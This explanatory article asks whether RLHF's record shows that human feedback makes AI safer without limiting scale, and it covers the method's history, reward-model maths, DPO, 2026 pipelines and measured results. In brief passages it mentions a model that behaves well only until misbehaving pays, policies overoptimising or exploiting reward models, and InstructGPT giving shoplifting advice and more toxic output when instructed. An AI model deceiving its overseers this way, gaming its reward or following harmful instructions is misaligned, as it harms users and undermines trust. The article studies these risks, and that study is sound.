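# Does RLHF show that human involvement can make AI safer without limiting how far it scales?

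## The claim, and three meanings of "scalable"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. It grew out of AI safety research and helped turn programs that predict text into the chatbots people now use every day. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of present-day alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and says that all the leading laboratories use it.

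The record of RLHF can be used to argue that human involvement can make AI safer without limiting how far it scales. People's judgements during training made the models both more helpful and safer, while the models kept growing and gaining ability. If this is right, a developer gives up little by keeping people involved. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came close to making the whole argument early on. It describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant on crowdworkers' choices, and it reports "essentially no cost to performance".

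Some parts of the argument could be true while others are false. Human feedback might make models more helpful without making them safer, or it might do both but make them less capable. Anyone can test helpfulness and safety by comparing a model before and after the training. The claim about scaling is harder to test because people use "scalable" to mean at least three different things.

### From predicting text to answering questions

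Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so making the model bigger does not by itself close the gap.

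Post-training comes after pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In RLHF, it learns from preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known one, running a test suite or using a proof checker.

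In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Each recorded choice is a human label. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to predict which answer people would prefer. The first model, called the policy, then answers many more prompts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of answer that the reward model scores highly.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the safety rationale for RLHF: if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training shifts the model towards safer outputs. According to the paper, this assumes that raters can recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

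Developers mostly describe the target as "helpful" and "harmless", and often add "honest". Ouyang and colleagues call a model helpful if it helps users solve their task, and harmless if it does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it lacks, and steers the user away from a bad plan, such as building a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to help build a bomb, and ideally notices when someone has disguised such a request. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user wants help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, and they leave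 responsibility for defining it with whoever deploys the system.

In practice the definition can be even looser. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better of two responses, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse one. "Harmless" in this literature therefore mainly describes answers in conversation. This is narrower than "safe" in the sense of a powerful system that stays under human control, and evidence for one is at best partial evidence for the other.

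### Where RLHF came from

The early experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports the best-known result, a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from 900 bits of feedback, equivalent to about 900 either-or choices. Safety was already a motive, because a goal that a programmer writes by hand and gets slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. With this method, a person who can tell a good backflip from a bad one does not need to write the goal down.

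In 2020 OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 80 contractors as judges. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT, an assistant that follows written instructions of all kinds. Bai and colleagues published their assistant a month later.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, never regarded RLHF as a finished solution. He thought the simplest plausible alignment strategies all had people, perhaps with AI help, evaluate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then trained the model to favour the actions that scored well. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well only until misbehaving was to its advantage. Christiano wanted to work on fixes, but these also depend on learning from scarce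 and expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers thought impractical before 2017, so the basic version had to come first. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 with a similar plan to build on RLHF by having AI systems debate one another before a human judge.

Some safety researchers think work on RLHF did net harm, because it made language models commercially attractive and so drew money into building stronger ones. This objection largely grants the claim about scaling, since it holds that human feedback sped scaling up. Christiano replies that the acceleration was small and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. But he also rejects counting progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, which is roughly the step that the broader argument from RLHF's record relies on.

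RLHF remains central. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "principal paradigm" for fine-tuning AI models and write that training for helpfulness and harmlessness still relies mainly on human feedback. They also call people's approval a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour. The training around RLHF has changed. According to Lambert's history, the standard recipe in 2022 was the InstructGPT sequence of imitation, reward model and reinforcement learning, but by 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had become the centrepiece. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. That share covers every kind of reinforcement learning. In describing where the computing power goes,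 Lambert mentions tasks that run for hours and AI models that grade the results, but does not mention more people comparing answers.

### What "scalable" can mean

Scaling with model size means that the method keeps working, without reducing capability, as models and computing power grow. The relevant measure is the alignment tax, the capability that a model loses as a side effect of becoming helpful and safe. Bai and colleagues found this tax in their small models but not in their large ones, as a supporter of the claim would hope.

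For human labour to scale, it has to stay affordable as training grows, and adding more of it has to keep bringing improvement. Cost was the obstacle in 2017. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person score all of it. They used a reward model for almost all of the scoring, so human judges looked at less than 1% of what the learner did.

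Scaling beyond human skill means that the method still gives correct guidance when the work is too hard for people to judge. RLHF goes partway. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people "can only *recognize*" and could not necessarily demonstrate, such as the backflip, which no contractor could have performed by steering the robot's joints. But RLHF still depends on people being able to judge the result, and when they can't, their labels may be wrong.

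The 2020 summarisation project shows how a method can pass one of these tests and fail another. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size) wrote better summaries after human feedback than a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned by imitation. Feedback also worked at 6.7 billion parameters, where judges preferred the model's summaries to those written by the people who had posted the original text. Within the range tested, the method scaled with model size. It worked because a contractor can read a Reddit post and two short summaries and form a sound opinion. OpenAI expected that collecting enough judgements would take very long if the task were to answer questions that need a lot of research to verify. It left such tasks to future work, with AI tools for the judges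 as one possible remedy. The limit in that example is human time. For still harder questions, extra time would not help, because the judge could not tell which answer was right.

Even safety researchers confuse the meanings of "scalable." *The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay, argues that safety methods ought to improve as computing power grows. One reader replied that RLHF already does, because larger reward models are harder to exploit. Another pointed out that "scalable" in "scalable oversight" usually refers to extending human-level supervision to systems whose abilities exceed the human level. RLHF could improve with computing power, as the essay asks, and still not extend supervision to those systems.

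### Four kinds of human involvement

"Human involvement" is as loose a phrase as "scalable". RLHF is known for one kind, labelling answers, in which many people make many small judgements that are used as training data.

Writing principles is a different job from labelling responses. OpenAI said of its summarisation work that the method can optimise for a well-defined behaviour but cannot determine what that behaviour should be. Somebody has to decide that, and a developer can write the decision down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long document of this sort, which asks Claude models to be "exceptionally helpful" while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to rank responses. In 2022, the contractors did the ranking. When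 an AI model does it instead, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the human contribution shrinks from thousands of labels to one document and the thought behind it.

People also design tasks and tests. With RLVR, someone still has to choose the problems and decide what counts as a pass, even though no one has to compare answers. People also direct or audit the research itself by choosing which experiments to run, inspecting the results, and changing plans.

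Evidence about one kind of involvement does not necessarily apply to the others. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the last two in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They had an AI research agent build benchmarks, sets of test problems with automatic grading, under varying amounts of human direction. An outside model, Claude Opus 5, scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent devised alone, so that benchmark is nearly useless for telling strong models apart. When a person stated in one sentence what to test (whether an author's rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism), the score fell to 83.1. With a detailed specification and a hand-picked set of sources, it fell to 65.9. On a second topic, spotting research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

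These experiments are small. Each benchmark has ten problems, and the single unaided run chose its own subject, which may explain part of the first gap. Li and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison by splitting one project in two after its fifth round and giving human guidance to only one branch. The guided branch ended with the harder benchmark, so a few pages of expert direction helped a good deal here. This result doesn't show whether a crowdworker can judge a chatbot's answer, and RLHF's success with crowdworkers gave no reason to expect it.

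RLHF's results came partly from the labels used to train the reward model and partly from researchers' auditing of those labels. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the resulting models reflected this. For its 2020 work, the company defined quality more carefully, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and tracked how often labellers agreed with its researchers.

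Some people, including the Meta researchers Weston and Foerster, take RLHF's success as a reason to keep people in the process. Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), counts RLHF among the breakthroughs that human researchers worked hard to find and calls for people and AI to go on improving AI together. Others, including the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton, think that human data limits what AI can achieve. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* says Sutton's new company is aiming for agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

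Investors have backed the second view heavily. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a $5 billion valuation for the start-up of David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, which pursues superintelligence through reinforcement learning by trial and error. Silver's approach doesn't use a labeller, but somebody still designs the task, and in Kahn's description of the technique, the person who trains the model sets the reward.

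## How human comparisons become a training signal

Ouyang and colleagues published the size of the dataset used at each step of InstructGPT's RLHF training, so readers can count the human work.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Human work for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A base model and example answers | A model that answers in the right form | Answers to 12,725 prompts |
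| Comparisons | Several answers from that model to each prompt | Rankings from best to worst | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
| Reward model | The rankings | A model that can score any answer | No new labels |
| Policy optimisation | The reward model and 31,144 unlabelled prompts | A policy whose answers score higher | No new labels |
| Another round | Answers from the new policy | A new reward model, then a new policy | More rankings |

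### What the labellers do

The 40 contractors began by writing example answers to prompts. They also wrote about 11,300 of the 12,725 prompts for these demonstrations, because customers rarely sent GPT-3, the base model, anything phrased as an instruction. The contractors did somewhat less writing than these counts suggest, since the team made several training examples from one instruction by swapping the sample cases in it. Once an early version of the trained model was in use, its customers supplied 80% of the prompts for comparisons and all of those for reinforcement learning.

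Most developers don't rely on imitation alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that good answers are slow and expensive to write, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness can't be captured in a single correct answer. Choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing one.

Each contractor saw between four and nine answers to a prompt, rated each one from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as violent content, and ranked the whole set. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap a lot. When the team shuffled them together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this.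 The number of ranked prompts, or of answers read, is therefore a better measure of human labour than the number of pairs.

Labellers also need to know what "better" means. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while labelling the training data. They reversed the order for the final evaluation, explaining that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from the ones used to judge the finished assistant. The later steps can't correct this mismatch because they rely on the labels.

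### From rankings to scores

The reward model is a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. Its training data recorded which answers people preferred, without giving any answer a correct score.

To get from wins to scores, developers assume a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

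P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people will prefer A is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is 1 point higher, 88% if it is 2 points higher, and 95% if it is 3 points higher. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

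Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the labellers' actual choices look as probable as possible. For a single pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) is short for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average over all pairs, and the pairs that the model has in the wrong order pull hardest on its parameters.

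A single comparison does not record how strongly the person preferred one answer, a drawback that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The Bradley–Terry model estimates strength from consistency, assigning a large gap between two answers' scores when people nearly always choose the same one and a small gap when they split. It treats an even split the same way whether people barely care or two camps have strong, opposing preferences.

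InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test how well reward models generalise to new labellers, the team split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72% of the time and those of the remaining group 70% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

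### Training the policy on the scores

Training continues from here without further human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the model that learned from demonstrations. In each episode, the policy answers one prompt and the reward model scores the answer. Training then makes that answer more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much any single update can change the policy.

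If the score were the only target, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any that the labellers had compared, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. This is how overoptimisation starts. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to give each answer than the starting model was. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

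This objective has an exact best solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work. Multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of those products over all possible answers.

Suppose a model answers a question with a vague answer 80% of the time and a clear one 20% of the time. The reward model gives the vague answer 0 and the clear answer 1, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 for the vague answer and 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48, for the clear one. Dividing by their total of 2.28 gives 35% for the vague answer and 65% for the clear one.

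The best policy gives the clear answer only 65% of the time, for a reward of 0.65, a penalty of 0.24, and a net value of 0.41. Always giving the clear answer would raise the reward to 1 but also raise the penalty to about 0.8, for a net value of 0.2. Leaving the policy alone would also give 0.2, since the average reward is 0.2 and there is no penalty.

A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. With β at 2, the probability of the clear answer would rise only from 20% to 29%. With β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, the ideal policy in this example would give the clear answer practically every time. Real training runs only approach the ideal, because the policy learns from the limited number of answers it tries, so the result also depends on when developers stop training. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its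 title with the statisticians' survey, that much research on RLHF training is about how to use a "KL budget", an allowance of distance from the starting model.

The method also depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand. The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer that the model almost never gives needs an enormous reward to become common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". This is one reason demonstrations usually come first. It is probably also one reason a modest number of comparisons can change a model's behaviour so much, since most of the knowledge and skill is already there from pre-training.

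As the policy improves, its answers become less like the ones the labellers compared. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new answers, fit a new reward model and train again. Ouyang and colleagues did little of this, and most of their comparisons covered answers from models trained only on demonstrations. According to Lambert, Meta documented five RLHF steps for its 2023 model Llama 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that RLHF is rarely a single pass in production systems, and that teams keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. Labelling is therefore better thought of as an ongoing expense.

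### How far the labels stretch

A small amount of human ranking can support training on many more answers because the reward model scores answers that no person reads. InstructGPT's appendix reports 256,000 episodes per reinforcement-learning run, so the reward model scored 256,000 answers in each run. Contractors had ranked answers to 33,207 prompts, so each run produced about 7.7 scored answers for every one of those prompts.

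The ratio is smaller when one counts answers instead of prompts. Each prompt had four to nine answers, so the contractors ranked somewhere between 133,000 and 299,000 answers. The reward model scored a comparable number in one run, 0.9 to 1.9 answers for each one the contractors ranked.

Most of the saving in human labeling came from reusing the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used the same one to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the largest policy needed no more labels than the smallest. The three runs produced 768,000 scored answers, or about 23 for each prompt whose answers people had ranked. They also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the demonstration-trained model to keep.

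More recent training relies far more heavily on the reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes an RLHF stage in which the policy writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every training step. Comparing every pair of answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and has the reward model compare each one only with the next, which takes 16. The reward model, itself an AI model, makes all 2,048 comparisons in each step.

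The human preferences behind that reward model came from an existing dataset of rated answers, HelpSteer3, and an existing set of votes from a public site where users compare chatbots. NVIDIA added some AI-generated safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data for a different model. Once people have made a comparison, developers can use it for any number of models. Each extra score from a reward model then takes only computing time, though the scores aren't guaranteed to be right.

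### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the formula for the ideal policy around. If every reward leads to an ideal policy, then every policy implies a reward:

r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every answer the model could give. But Z is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels out. In the earlier example, the probability of the clear answer rose from 20% to 65%, and that of the vague one fell from 80% to 35%. Putting those numbers into the formula with β at 0.5 gives a reward gap of 1, the same gap the example started with.

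A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to people's choices, using the same kind of loss as for a reward model:

loss = −log σ(β × log(chosen now / chosen at start) − β × log(rejected now / rejected at start))

"Now" is the answer's probability under the policy, and "at start" is its probability under the starting model. Training makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and it adjusts the policy most on the pairs it has most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO did, and it matched or improved the quality of summaries and of replies in short dialogues.

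DPO saves a lot of computing and engineering, but someone still has to say which answer in each pair is better, and the starting model has usually learned from demonstrations. DPO can also get less out of each label, because its basic form trains only on the labelled pairs, without a reward model to score thousands of new answers that nobody has read.

Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to want to save effort by reusing a public set of preferences. The answers in such a set usually come from another model. If that model isn't available as a starting point, the researchers first train their own model on the preferred answers, which brings it closer to the one that produced the data.

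The pairs don't have to come from people. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes using the DPO loss on vision tasks for a model that handles text, images and sound, with answers labelled good or bad according to whether they were correct. The formula is the same as with human labels, but "chosen" means correct rather than preferred by a person.

### How pipelines combine the pieces in 2026

According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly published recipe from 2024, used roughly a million demonstrations (mostly written by AI models), a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. Most of the reinforcement learning for R1, the 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek added reward models for general preferences in the final stage.

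In 2026 many developers train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one. According to Lambert's book, Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Lambert said in a November 2026 talk that the latest GPT models also use this approach.

NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models describe the training process in unusual detail. AI models write most of the demonstrations, sometimes starting from a small amount of expert work. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes taking 565 expert-written questions about company accounts and applying them to different companies and years. One AI model reworded the questions and drafted answers, and a larger one picked the best draft. This produced 366,243 question-and-answer pairs, about 650 for each expert-written question.

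Reinforcement learning then combines automatic checks with preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage in which each type of task has its own grader. A competition programming answer has to compile and run against tests, and it gets 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Where no such check exists, a reward model scores the answer.

Unlike InstructGPT's reward model, the NVIDIA model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers. It then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and rates how much better one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 6. During training, its reward falls in proportion to the distance between its scores and those in the preference data. NVIDIA chose this design because several earlier studies had found that reward models that write out their reasoning generalize better to unfamiliar answers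 than Bradley–Terry models do.

After the mixed stage, the Nemotron 3.5 Super team trained specialist models for reasoning, agent work, and images and video, plus an "alignment teacher" for conversation. The alignment teacher was trained mainly through RLHF, on data that included newly collected preferences. To merge the specialists, the team had the final model write answers, calculated how likely the relevant specialist would have been to write each word, and trained the final model towards those probabilities. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of merging and 30% in the second. RLHF was therefore the main training method for only one of several specialists, and it mostly shapes how the final model converses.

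Preferences can also keep automatic checks from narrowing a model too much. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports adding RLHF data while training a specialist model in instruction following and factual accuracy, so that it would stay generally helpful and not overfit to its checkable tasks. After each round of RLHF, the team also tested the chat specialist, identified its weaknesses and put together data to address them. The reward model could judge by written principles, so the team could change what it rewarded without retraining it.

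*What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work with checkable results, though they still need people to create the tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tested five sets of tasks that experts built for the data company Surge AI, training a fresh copy of the model's add-on parameters on each set. The training used no demonstrations or KL penalty, and the reward came from automatic checks or written grading criteria. The software-engineering set raised the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%.

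## Measured effects on helpfulness, safety and capability

InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant, both from 2022, provided the foundational evidence on how RLHF affects language models. Their models are far behind those of 2026, so the results are now historical. But both teams published scores for models with and without RLHF, the comparison needed to assess claims about its effects.

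### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang and colleagues compared all three sizes of InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, with GPT-3 given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, and with a model fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations. Two of the researchers competed to write the prompt, each spending an hour on it. Labellers judged the models' answers to requests from customers who had supplied none of the training data.

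The labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and over GPT-3 with the coaxing prompt 71% of the time. A good prompt can therefore provide some of the improvement without further training, presumably because the base model could already do many of these tasks and mainly lacked a cue to answer.

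InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should draw only on a text the user supplies, the rate of invented content fell from 41% to 21%. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. On these questions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

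The safety results were weaker. InstructGPT and GPT-3 were tested on continuing passages from a collection that tends to draw out offensive text. When both were told to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones, so when both were told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 at the largest size, against 0.29 for GPT-3.

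The team measured bias using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and checked whether the model gave one version a higher probability. InstructGPT was not significantly less biased than GPT-3, and it favored one version more strongly when instructed to be respectful.

When asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same kind, while InstructGPT gave advice. Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation. They had told labellers to put helpfulness first when judging the training data, which explains the tendency. InstructGPT is strong evidence that RLHF makes a model more helpful and fair evidence that it makes a model more truthful. It is hardly evidence that RLHF makes a model refuse harmful requests, because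 the team did not train for that.

### The alignment tax and its repair

RLHF also cost InstructGPT some ability. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on public tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
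| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows results for a model trained to recover the lost ability. Each update trained it both to give high-scoring answers and to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The team used eight times as many pieces of this text as scored answers, which doubled the training time. The model regained most of the lost ability, and labellers liked it about as much as the one trained without the extra text.

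A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Raising it to 100 times its usual strength on the smallest model still did not fully remove the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty only measures how far the model's outputs have shifted on customers' prompts, so it gives little protection to skills those prompts don't use.

Some of the measured loss may come from the style of the answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the demonstration-only model scored 15.8 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 27.5, but with examples it did no worse than GPT-3. DROP scores answers by their overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose marks even if it understands the passage equally well. The examples show how short the answer should be. Style can't explain all of the loss, because the model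 trained with RLHF and no added pre-training text did badly even with examples.

RLHF took little compute compared with pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so RLHF added less than 2%. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more alignment work on existing models was a better investment than training larger models. The compute comparison dates from 2022 and leaves out the contractors' time.

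A low alignment tax matters for safety because developers can decline to use methods that make their models much less capable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the extreme example of everyone building only AI as weak as that of 2010. Such AI could not cause a catastrophe, but the plan would fail because too many developers would want something better.

### Anthropic's study and the effect of size

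Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities, and for large language models they answered with "an almost-categorical no". They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Their small models scored much lower after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base versions when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

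A few examples are enough to get a base model to answer questions, so the gain from RLHF without examples probably reflects better answering rather than more knowledge. The equal scores with examples are better evidence that RLHF did not make large models less capable.

Bai and colleagues found the same with specialised skills. When they applied RLHF on ordinary conversation to models already trained on computer code, the models got better at programming tests, presumably because they followed the instructions more closely. Adding summarisation to the reward model's training did not make it worse at evaluating either conversation or summaries.

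To explain why size would help, Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models learn more effectively from fine-tuning and are much less prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. They warn that anyone who studied only small models could reach the wrong conclusion about large ones. The same warning applies to their own results, because a 52-billion-parameter model from 2022 is small and simple next to the systems that the claim is now about.

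InstructGPT doesn't show the same reversal. Before the team added pre-training text, RLHF lowered SQuADv2 scores, measured with examples in the prompt, by 10.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10.0 for the 6-billion one and 17.8 for the 175-billion one. The losses were 3.8, 3.0 and 7.5 points on DROP, and 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 on translation. The largest model lost the most on all three tests. Different tests account for part of the disagreement, since Anthropic's average didn't include translation. But both studies used HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved after RLHF while OpenAI's largest scored lower until the pre-training text was added.

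So size alone did not remove the alignment tax. Anthropic got a better result with a smaller model after skipping the demonstration stage and using different data, which suggests that training details matter at least as much as size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who again found that RLHF reduced models' skill in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Their most effective remedy was model merging, which blends the parameters of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained.

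These results support the claim that RLHF scales with model size reasonably well. Both teams produced large models that people preferred and that kept nearly all of their measured ability, though OpenAI needed extra work to achieve this.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected human judgements of helpfulness and harm separately, so they could measure how much the two conflict. If someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, for example, a rater judging only helpfulness prefers the detailed plan, while a rater judging only harm prefers the refusal. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did "much worse than chance" on the other, getting well under half of the comparisons right, because they had learned a rule, such as "more detail is better", that the other set of labels contradicts.

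Reward models trained on both helpful and harmless data learned to give high scores to help with ordinary requests and to polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models were better at both kinds of comparison, and the proportion of helpful to harmless data mattered much less for them. Presumably a small model can apply only a crude rule, while a larger one can distinguish between kinds of request and apply the right rule to each.

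The finished assistants followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers could provoke harmful responses far more easily from the assistant trained only for helpfulness than from the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which was still very helpful. This is the best early evidence that human feedback can improve both together. The conflict between the two goals eased, but the team could still measure it in the trained assistants.

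Later researchers have tried to manage the conflict by keeping the two scores apart. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The policy then has to solve

maximise: expected reward, while expected cost ≤ τ

where τ is the amount of harm the developer will tolerate. Under a single combined score, enough helpfulness can pay for some harm. Under a limit, it can't.

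Chittepu and colleagues also hold back some of the data for a final test. They calculate an upper bound on the average cost, which allows for the luck of the sample:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the number of test answers and t depends on how confident the developer wants to be. Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 1. At 95% confidence, the bound with 1,000 answers is about −0.05, so the model passes. With 100 answers it is about +0.07, so the procedure returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

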